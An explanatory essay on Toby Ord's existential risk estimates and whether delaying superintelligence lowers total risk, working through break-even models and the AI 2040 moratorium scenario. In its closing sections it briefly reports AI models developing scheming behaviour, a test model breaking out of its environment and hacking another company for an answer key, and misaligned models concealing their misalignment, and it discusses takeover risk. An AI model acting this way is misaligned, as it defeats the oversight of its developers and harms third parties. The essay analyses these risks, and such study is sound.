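# Toby Ord's existential risk estimates and whether delaying AI raises or lowers total risk

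## What did Ord estimate, and where do the numbers come from?

Toby Ord is an Australian philosopher at the University of Oxford who studies threats to humanity's long-term future. In his book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, he estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from each of these threats, including asteroids and artificial intelligence. He put the total chance over the following hundred years at about 1 in 6. The largest risk was unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at 1 in 10.

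Ord's estimates are a common starting point for working out how delaying advanced AI would affect total risk. If AI is the greatest danger ahead, taking longer to build it could make it safer. But humanity would spend the extra years exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe and very capable AI might help to remove. A delay would lower total risk only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than it increased the risk from these other dangers.

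### Four terms

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is that destruction itself, and a numerical estimate of existential risk gives the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. Extinction is the obvious case. Ord gave two others in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world permanently. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors could eventually recover.

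The other two terms are state risk and transition risk. A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, a nuclear war could start in any year that nuclear arsenals exist, so twenty years carry roughly twice the risk of ten. A transition risk comes from going through a change, such as building the first superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). It depends much more on how well people handle the change than on how much time passes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls transition risk "step risk".

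Fitch pointed out in one of his questions to Ord that state risks are a reason to move quickly, while transition risks are a reason to be careful. These two aims conflict in the case of AI, because the quickest way out of the state risks is through a dangerous transition.

### The estimates

A single table lists Ord's personal estimates of the chance that each risk will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

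| Risk | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
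| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **Total human-caused risk** | **about 1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **about 1 in 6** |

The total is roughly what the rows imply. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one: 0.9 for AI, 29/30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, 0.98 for the "other" row, 0.999 for each of three more rows, and two factors so close to 1 that they hardly change the result. The product is about 0.82, leaving an 18% chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 5.6.

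Two of the larger rows are catch-alls. The "other" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes that spacecraft bring back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by a researcher who signs as MichaelA. The "unforeseen" row covers dangers nobody has thought of yet. War between great powers has no row because Ord treats it as something that makes other catastrophes more likely. He told Fitch that ruling it out might remove a tenth of the total risk.

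Ord asked readers not to take the numbers in his table as objective or precise. They are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and he wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can introduce an error of similar size, up to a factor of √10, or about 3.16. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether even this margin is wide enough.

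Ord's estimates can't be checked by counting, because an existential catastrophe has never happened and nobody could tally repeated ones. He told Fitch that people studying these risks have to make do with evidential probabilities, which combine the best available evidence with inductive reasoning and some forward thinking. He conceded that scientists are less comfortable with this kind of number.

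### What the natural figures rest on

The evidence behind the rows varies widely in quality and is strongest for the natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a constant 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 540 million. Unless humanity has been extraordinarily lucky, the natural risk is therefore far below 1% per century.

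Humanity's survival record sets an upper limit on the natural risk but doesn't determine its value. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries is about 13.5%, which is low but plausible. At 1 in 10,000, it is 82%. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that the limit is below about 1 in 2,000, and he referred them to a 2019 paper with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall for the full mathematics. In another interview, Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), he gave a looser limit of about 1 in 1,000. He also said there that a typical species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which suggests a rate near the 1 in 10,000 in his table.

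This reasoning covers even natural dangers that nobody has discovered, since humanity has survived those too, but it assumes that the natural risk has not been rising. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out, following Ord, that the reasoning also works better for extinction than for collapse or permanent dystopia. For most of those 2,000 centuries, there was no civilisation to collapse.

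### What the human-caused figures rest on

Human-made dangers have no comparable record. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, and the technologies that worry Ord most are newer or do not yet exist, so he had to reason about how these dangers could lead to catastrophe.

Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change mostly fell when he considered how each could cause an existential catastrophe. He found no known scientific pathway by which a full-scale war with existing arsenals would lead to extinction, and no solid account of how it would end civilisation for good. On climate, he told Fitch that he had expected to rule out runaway warming but could not quite do so on the science. He could not be more than perhaps 99% sure that humanity would survive a very severe warming event. Since such an event is itself unlikely, that doubt is consistent with an estimate of around 1 in 1,000.

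Ord gives intent a lot of weight in his pandemic estimates. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at more than 300 times the risk from natural ones. He told Wiblin and colleagues that evolution favours pathogens that spread, and killing every host doesn't help them do that, whereas a weapons programme or a cult might be trying to kill everyone. He attributed less of the risk to research that makes existing diseases more dangerous in order to study them, because the resulting strains are only somewhat worse than the wild ones.

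The AI figure is the product of two judgements, which Ord set out in the same interview. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he saw an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future, and so a 20% chance that it does not:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10.

The 50% has some outside support. Ord told Fitch about a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Ord gave the same 50% for a whole century, which was, if anything, cautious.

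The 20% is closer to bare judgement. Ord argues that humans control their own fate, while chimpanzees live at the mercy of humans, because humans have greater mental abilities. A system that surpassed humanity in those abilities could therefore take control. Aligning it with human interests might prevent that, but the people working directly on the problem have found it harder than expected, and some of them are among the most worried. In the book, Ord thinks one should begin with an overall impression of how likely the danger is and then adjust for the evidence. He rejects the sceptical alternative of giving so speculative a danger a tiny probability until hard evidence arrives. Where evidence is thin, as he agrees it is here, the starting point strongly affects the estimate.

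Ord's total of 1 in 6 also assumes that humanity will wake up to these dangers and make serious efforts against them. With business as usual, he thought the total would be about twice as high, or 1 in 3. His 1 in 10 for AI therefore already assumes a fair amount of safety work over the century. When estimating the effect of delay, anyone who lowers that figure to account for the same work is counting its benefits twice.

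### What changed by 2024

Ord reassessed four of the risks in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He concluded that climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk had gone up, while the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He declined to give new numbers, saying that the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none had moved that far.

The worst climate outcomes, which account for nearly all of the existential risk from climate change, had come to look less likely. The world was clearly not following the highest of the standard emissions pathways. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. When Ord wrote the book, the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value. By 2024 the likely range was 2.5 to 4°C, and scientists were 95% confident that the value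 was below 5°C.

On nuclear war, he pointed to the Russian invasion of Ukraine and to the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. He also warned that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, would expire in two years. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that it lapsed on 5 February 2026, and that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits informally. In *Nukes Without Limits*, the Council on Foreign Relations notes reports of talks on a successor but judges that both countries seem ready to deploy more weapons. Since Ord's low figure for nuclear war depended partly on the size of the arsenals in 2020, the prospect of more deployed weapons strengthens his 2024 view that the risk is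 rising.

Pandemic risk was harder to sum up. Governments spent disappointingly little on defences after Covid, and language models could give more people access to dangerous biological knowledge. But several Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

### AI since the review

Ord's remarks about AI in that talk have become outdated fastest. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to beat any opponent, and he described the danger of such an agent seizing control. In the talk, he argued that this scenario no longer applied directly because language models were not inherently agents. They had also absorbed vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong, which changed the problem from teaching machines about human values to making them care about those values. And because they learned from human text, he thought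 they might level off near human ability unless someone found a new approach.

Developers did find one when they began to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, Ord described how this had given once-passive models goal-seeking and even scheming behaviour. As of late 2026, the leading models routinely work as agents and have passed the human level in parts of mathematics. One disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Two of the reassuring points from 2024, the lack of agency and the possible plateau, are therefore much weaker. The point about human values still stands, and Ord has since added that current models reason in readable human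 language, which he regards as an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety.

The first factor in his multiplication now looks low as well. If superintelligence this century is nearly certain, and the 20% stays where it was, the sum becomes:

1 × 0.2 = 0.2, or 1 in 5.

Putting that in place of the 1 in 10 raises the total for all risks from about 18% to about 27%.

Ord would probably not go quite that far. His newer numbers concern timing. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science. His 80% interval for advanced AI runs from about three years to more than a hundred. If that interval leaves the usual 10% at each end, he sees at least a 10% chance that the wait is longer than a century. The first factor is then at most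 about 0.9, and the product at most about 18%.

The 20% also probably can't stay fixed if the first factor changes. Ord set it when superintelligence might have been many decades away, leaving all that time to prepare. An early arrival leaves less time. Nobody knows how far the readable reasoning and the training on human text make up for that, and Ord has not estimated it.

### Ord on slowing down

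In 2020 Ord opposed trying to slow technology in general. He told the Future of Life Institute that this would be extremely difficult in practice, because if one country held back, others could go ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. He thought that arguing against technological progress would be "a really poor use of their energies" for the few people thinking seriously about the long-term future, and would probably alienate the people they hoped to persuade. He preferred to work on improving humanity's wisdom, including building better institutions for international cooperation. He also thought that humanity could not fulfil its potential without better technology, because natural hazards would eventually wipe out humanity.

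By July 2026 Ord was arguing for a moratorium on superintelligence. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he recalls wondering about 15 years earlier whether there should be a moratorium on AI that improves itself, when nobody could build such a thing and the proposal was too strange to discuss. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause implies that development restarts automatically, while under a moratorium society would need a compelling case for lifting the ban.

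The two positions are compatible, since stopping one technology is a much smaller demand than slowing all of them. But he has clearly become more hopeful about coordination, the difficulty of which was his main practical objection in 2020. He now thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, once the danger is visible in existing systems and leaders fear for their own families and countries. He draws hope from the Cold War, when each side sawed bombers in half on the runway so the other's spy planes could see it. He also points to human cloning, which most researchers avoid because they think it is wrong, even without inspectors in every laboratory.

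Separately from his probability estimates, Ord argues that nobody has established the legitimacy to build superintelligence, and that building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. He accepts that a moratorium could backfire, because computing power might accumulate while it lasted and many developers might wait just below the threshold, ready to race when it ended. He does not yet know where to draw the line. The options he has raised include a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on how much they may grow each year, and a cap on the computing power used for automated AI research.

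## How much existential risk does each year without advanced AI add?

The longer a moratorium on superintelligence lasts, the longer humanity is exposed to the other dangers in Ord's table. His estimates for those dangers cover a century, and together they average about 0.09% a year, or 1 chance in 1,100. It is less clear how much of that risk a delay would add.

### From centuries to years

Suppose that a danger is equally likely to strike in any year. If the chance of catastrophe over a century is p, the chance of getting through the century is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through one year is the hundredth root of that. The yearly risk is therefore:

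1 − (1 − p)^(1/100)

For small risks, this is almost the same as dividing by 100.

The best-understood dangers add very little. Natural disasters (0.01%), natural pandemics (0.01%), nuclear war (0.1%), climate change (0.1%) and other environmental damage (0.1%) add up to 0.32% a century, or about 0.003% a year. If these were the only dangers, waiting 300 years for superintelligence would carry an existential risk of about 1%.

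Most of the background risk comes from Ord's three larger entries: engineered pandemics and his two catch-alls. With these included, and AI left out, the chance of escaping every danger for a century is:

0.9968 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 0.98 ≈ 0.913

That leaves a risk of 8.7% a century. The hundredth root of 0.913 is about 0.9991, so the yearly risk is about 0.09%.

| Source of background risk | Per century | Per year | Share of total |
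|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 0.32% | 0.003% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.034% | 37% |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 3.3% | 0.034% | 37% |
| Other human-caused risks | 2.0% | 0.020% | 22% |
| **All except AI** | **8.7%** | **0.09%** | **100%** |

Nearly all the risk added by waiting thus comes from the entries that people understand least, and well over half comes from the two catch-alls. If all of Ord's figures were off by the factor of 3 he allows for, the yearly risk could be as low as 0.03% or as high as 0.28%.

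The constant rate is also a simplification. The tools for engineering a pandemic are still improving, so the risk next year could be well below the average for the century. But Ord's estimate for the century may also include some years in which a safe superintelligence protects humanity, which would lower the average. Suppose superintelligence arrives halfway through the century in half of all cases and ends the other dangers. Humanity would then be exposed for 75 years on average, and the rate during those years would be about 0.12%.

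### Why AI's 10% is different

It is a mistake to divide Ord's 10% for AI by 100 and count the result, 0.1% a year, as a risk of waiting, because building superintelligence is a transition risk. In a decade when nobody builds a superintelligence, the chance that one takes over is zero, not 1%. The mistake matters because 0.1% a year is more than all the other risks of waiting combined. The danger from AI remains at the end of the decade, and its size depends on what people did with the time.

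AI systems already in use are a partial exception. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use, where each extra month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months, which leaves the danger from training unchanged but lengthens the exposure to models in use.

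That exposure could be far larger than the background risk. Gan's scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering. A 12-month pause at that point carries about a 2.8% chance of catastrophe during the pause if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime, some 30 times Ord's background rate of 0.09%. However, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Scaling the hazards down to match Ord's 20% chance of the transition going wrong would reduce the exposure to about 0.45%, still five times the background rate. The same pause lowers total risk in Gan's model, because computing power keeps growing and the developer later gets through the most dangerous levels faster. Even so, the risk during a pause depends on which systems people are running at the time.

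### McAleese's comparison

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese compared the existential risk added by waiting a year for advanced AI with the risk removed by a year of safety research. He first estimated how dangerous a superintelligence would be if someone built it that year. With no work on alignment, he thought the chance of an existential catastrophe might be 90% or higher. Ord had assumed a great deal of such work in his 10% estimate. The amount done by 2022 was somewhere in between, so McAleese settled on 50%.

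He then guessed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He expected progress to slow because the easy discoveries would come first. But he expected more researchers to join, and their work to become more relevant as the design of the first superintelligence became clearer. He assumed that these effects would roughly cancel out, so the risk would fall at a steady rate.

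On these numbers, a year's delay reduces the risk from AI by 1 percentage point and adds 0.003 percentage points of state risk, so the reduction is about 300 times the increase. A 1,000-year delay would add about 3 percentage points of state risk, and on McAleese's own assumptions the last 950 years would do nothing for AI safety. He therefore goes too far in concluding that, if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could delay for 1,000 years without building up a significant amount of risk.

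The state risks come from Ord, but the 50%, the one point a year and the straight line are McAleese's guesses. He admitted that they were very uncertain and argued that getting within a factor of ten was good enough. That is a fair defence when the gap is 300-fold, but against the full 0.09% the gap is only about 11-fold, so a tenfold error would nearly close it.

McAleese treated engineered pandemics and Ord's two catch-all categories as transition risks from technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, with a combined chance of about 8%, rather than giving them a yearly figure. He thought this was similar to the 10% for AI, so his conclusion was conditional. Speeding up AI might lower total risk if the risk from these other technologies is higher than the risk from AI, or rising, but delaying AI would lower total risk if the risk from them is fairly low or falling.

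### The order in which technologies arrive

If the other technologies are transition risks too, total risk depends on whether they arrive before or after superintelligence. A safe superintelligence that came first could help humanity through the rest. If superintelligence came last, humanity would have to get through all the others without its help and then face the risk from AI as well.

Ord's figures show how much the order could be worth. Take his 20% for a transition to superintelligence and 8.4% for the other technologies together. If AI comes first and a safe one removes the other risks, the total is 20%. If AI comes last, it is:

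1 − (0.80 × 0.916) ≈ 27%

Getting AI first therefore lowers total risk by about 7 percentage points, provided that hurrying doesn't make AI more dangerous. McAleese thought it might, because it leaves less time for alignment. At his rate of one percentage point of added AI risk per year, bringing superintelligence forward by seven years would cancel the reduction.

McAleese preferred to change the order by holding back the other technologies. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against it. Superintelligence could then arrive late and still come before advanced nanotechnology. McAleese accepted that the necessary coordination might be hard. He also warned that war or severe climate change could make countries less willing to cooperate, a drawback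 of waiting that the 0.003% figure doesn't include.

### Would a safe AI end the other risks?

McAleese treats it as true by definition that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all the other risks. Counting the full 0.09% against delay requires the same assumption. If a safe AI removed only half of the background risk, a year's delay would add about 0.045%, because humanity would face the other half either way.

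Many people who worry about existential risk believe humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he points out that people who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning we should expect risk to rise.

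Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall are too weak. One is that humanity might become wiser and more united. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a united world would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as each of them does now, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural disasters are a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. Thorstad takes economic growth more seriously, since richer societies can afford more safety, but he doubts they will buy enough because each country would rather leave the expense to others.

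In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, as too large a subject for the paper. His objections therefore don't show that a safe superintelligence would fail to end it. But they suggest that making people richer or helping them settle space would not be enough, and that the AI would have to prevent catastrophes itself. In a 2022 comment quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and many other things, and that AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

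A system that powerful might keep the other risks close to zero. It could also let whoever controlled it impose a permanent dictatorship, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. So even a well-aligned AI would probably leave some background risk.

### What else changes during the wait

The 0.09% estimate also depends on the assumption that other technologies keep advancing while AI is delayed. Governments that could enforce a moratorium on superintelligence might also be able to restrict the most dangerous biotechnology. If they kept the risk of engineered pandemics at zero throughout the moratorium, each year of delay would add about 0.06% existential risk instead of 0.09%. The pandemic risk would return when the restrictions ended, unless a safe superintelligence had arrived by then.

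AI well short of superintelligence could raise the yearly risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

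Such an epidemic would be far from an existential catastrophe. But if the risk of an existential pandemic also rose fivefold, Ord's yearly figure for engineered pandemics would go from 0.034% to 0.17%, and the total background risk would reach about 0.23%. Stopping AI development before models had these abilities would avoid the increase, but stopping afterwards would leave the dangerous models in use and delay the advanced AI that might defend against them.

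The survey also gives some reason to think that Ord's average is too high for the next few years. Its forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. If the experts' 0.3% and Ord's 0.034% were both right for that year, about one in nine of these epidemics would have to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if most of Ord's risk comes later in the century, when the tools are better.

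### The economic case for speed

Some economists argue that faster progress makes humanity safer in the long run, even if it is more dangerous at first. In the simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, which they presented at an economics conference in January 2025, the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. The risk that builds up over all time is:

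X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly danger at that level and Ȧ is the speed of progress. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time humanity spends at each level, and so halves X. Dangerous inventions and the inventions that make the world safe both arrive sooner. If no level of technology is ever safe enough, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

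Stagnation is the worst option in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Risk rises at first, then falls as this willingness grows. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, faster growth can make each year more dangerous and still be worth it, because humanity gets through the dangerous years sooner.

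In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, existential risk is currently about 0.1% a year, and jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. This gain is close to what Ord's figures imply for ten years of background risk, but it doesn't independently support them, because the 0.1% is an assumption chosen to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern.

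The model is a poor guide to delaying AI alone, because all technology in it speeds up or slows down together. A moratorium on superintelligence could let work on vaccines and AI safety continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up, protective measures don't, and the chance of survival falls to zero. They also assume that governments will eventually strike the right balance between consumption and safety, which Thorstad doubts. They accept that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their result.

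Transition risk is a bigger problem for applying the model to AI. If each new technology carries a fixed risk no matter when people build it, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, as many people fear with AI, slowing down can lower the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find no general answer in this case, but in a December 2025 revision they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Growth above that rate would still add to the risk.

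## When would a delay lower total risk?

On Ord's figures, a delay needs to make the transition only slightly safer to lower total risk. Each year of delay adds 0.09% of background risk. To offset that, his 20% chance that the transition goes wrong has to fall by only about 0.4% of its value a year, or to about 19.93% in the first year.

### The break-even rule

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) credits the rule behind this figure to a minimalist model that Binder published in 2021. In the model, humanity can build a superintelligence whenever it likes but gets only one attempt. An aligned superintelligence makes humanity permanently safe, and an unaligned one destroys it. The only aim is to maximize the chance of permanent safety.

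Let m be the annual background risk and p the chance that a superintelligence launched at time t is aligned. Humanity's chance of lasting until t is e^(−mt), so the overall chance of success is:

e^(−mt) × p

Differentiating gives e^(−mt) × (p′ − mp), where p′ is the yearly rise in p. The chance of success therefore keeps growing as long as:

p′ / p > m

Delaying AI lowers total risk as long as the chance of alignment grows proportionally faster than background risk reduces humanity's chance of survival.

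Now suppose that the risk from AI, q = 1 − p, shrinks at a steady proportional rate r. Each year p rises by rq, so waiting helps while rq > m(1 − q). The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to:

q* = m / (m + r)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and r at 10%, the level of risk at which to launch is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change that level.

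If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and q* is 100%, so launching at once is the best choice in the model, however dangerous the AI is. This is because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity without a launch, so any chance of surviving a launch is an improvement. But if humanity could bring the background risk close to zero by other means, never launching might be the best choice.

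### Putting in Ord's figures

The right figure for AI here is 20%, Ord's estimate of the risk if superintelligence arrives this century, because a decision about when to launch depends on how dangerous the launch would be. His better-known 10% is lower only because it includes the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century.

The break-even rate is then:

r = m(1 − q) / q = 0.0009 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 0.0036, or about 0.4% a year

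The table shows what happens at other rates. Launching at once gives an 80% chance of success in every row.

| Yearly fall in AI risk (r) | AI risk at which to launch | Best wait | Success after best wait | Success after a 10-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% | none | 80% | 79% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 88 years | 85% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 31 years | 96% | 92% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 99% | 99% |

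If progress cuts AI risk by 10% a year, delay is clearly worthwhile. At 1% a year it is still worthwhile, but a ten-year delay lowers total risk by only about one percentage point, and a small mistake in carrying it out could cancel that gain. At 0.1% a year, delay raises total risk. The best delay is longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. With a starting risk of 20%, it never exceeds about 90 years at any steady rate of progress.

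Errors in Ord's background figure matter less than the choice of r. If the true background risk is three times higher, the break-even rate rises to about 1.1% a year, and if it is three times lower, the rate falls to about 0.1%. The 20% starting risk from AI is probably too low for a launch today, since Ord assumed that serious safety work would come first. A higher starting risk makes delay look better because it lowers the break-even rate, which is 0.09% a year at a starting risk of 50%. McAleese guesses that safety research removes one percentage point of risk a year. If the starting risk is 20%, that is an r of 5%, about 14 times the break-even rate at that risk.

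### What determines r?

Nobody has measured r. The closest evidence is the behaviour of recent AI models, which is mixed. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes today's models as slightly misaligned but still easy to get useful work out of. But in July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, pointed to a test in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company in search of an answer key. Kokotajlo also warned that a very capable misaligned model might realise it was misaligned and hide it. Better test results could therefore reflect either safer models or better concealment.

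The rate probably depends on when the delay happens. Bostrom expects moderate progress while researchers can study only the forerunners of a dangerous system, a burst once they can probe the system itself under controlled conditions, and slower progress after the easy discoveries run out. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for some weeks or months, at 25% for about a year, at 5% for several years, and at 2% from then on. These rates are assumptions, but even the 2% rate would justify waiting until the risk from AI was down to about 4%.

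Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before full deployment. This works only if people can study the system without losing control of it, and if a pause of a few months is long enough. Kokotajlo thinks it almost certainly isn't. He expects developers would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design.

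A delay can also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom shares Ord's worry that computing power would build up in the meantime, and adds that society would have no practice with intermediate systems. Work might also move to secret programmes or less cooperative countries. In any of these cases r could be negative, and the delay would then raise total risk even if there were no background risk. Bostrom also lists the opposite danger, that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban.

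Suppose a ten-year delay reduces AI risk by 10% a year if it holds, but ends in a race with a 30% risk if it doesn't. Delaying then lowers total risk, compared with launching immediately, only if the delay has more than about a 47% chance of holding. If the delay reduces AI risk by only 1% a year, that chance has to be above about 90%. Whether governments can enforce a delay may therefore matter more than any estimate in Ord's table.

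Rivalry also means that individual governments decide when to launch. A government that fears nuclear attack might put the yearly danger to its own country at 1%. If r is 10%, the best choice for that government would be to launch when AI risk is about 9%, ten times the level that is best for humanity. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 6% could prompt it to launch immediately. That would still be better than the same government launching three years later at 9% without the technique, but it would be worse if other countries could have used those three years to reach an agreement.

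### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by about ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the timetable set out by Hamamoto in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause new training runs and inspect each other's data centres. In this timetable, development restarts in 2030 with nearly all research in the open, then pauses again in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts. Those AIs work on alignment until regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence in 2040.

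On Ord's figures, the background risk over ten years would be about 0.9%. To break even, the plan would have to reduce the risk from AI from 20% to about 19.3%. That is a modest reduction for a decade in which the world's best researchers and a great many expert-level AIs would be working on the problem.

The authors expect much more. Hamamoto reports estimates by one of them, Eli Lifland, who gives a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI in a near-maximum-speed race and a 72% chance under the plan. The risk thus falls from 75% to 28%. Spread over ten years, this is:

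r = ln(75 / 28) / 10 ≈ 0.10, or 10% a year

Ord's background risk would reduce the 72% by less than one percentage point, compared with a gain of 47 points. But Lifland says he is very much not confident in the precise numbers. The plan also includes open research and mutual inspection, which might make AI safer even without extra years, so the 10% can't be attributed to the extra time alone. Avoiding a takeover also wouldn't rule out other existential catastrophes. Lifland gives only a 42% chance of a great future under the plan, compared with 10% for the race.

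If 28% of the risk remained in 2040, the rule would favour waiting longer, as long as AI risk was still falling by more than about 0.2% a year. The plan's main reasons for not waiting longer are the risks of the delay itself, and Astral Codex Ten gives three. The deal might collapse, as arms-control treaties often have. A country might secretly keep about 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous AI, which the group thinks would take more than a decade. As hardware and algorithms improve, training a dangerous system may eventually need only a few scattered machines that inspectors couldn't find.

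Alexander also considers background risk, which didn't make it into the main text of the scenario. As the delay goes on, he writes, the risk from AI falls and the other risks rise "until eventually they meet in the middle", which suggests a delay of decades, not centuries. But when to stop waiting depends on how much each risk changes per year, not on when the totals are equal. At r = 10%, the AI risk and the accumulated background risk are equal after about 23 years, but waiting keeps lowering total risk for another eight because each extra year still removes more risk than it adds. His conclusion holds for anyone who starts from Ord's 20%, but someone who starts from 75% and expects AI risk to fall by only 0.1% a year should wait more than 450 years.

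The plan may well not happen. Kokotajlo and a co-author, Thomas Larsen, acknowledged the political difficulties in Axios' *First look*, which mentions a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. According to Hamamoto, the authors give the plan a 3–15% chance and consider a race most likely, at 25–50%. The timing has also become harder. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. That would put the explosion two years before the scenario's deal.

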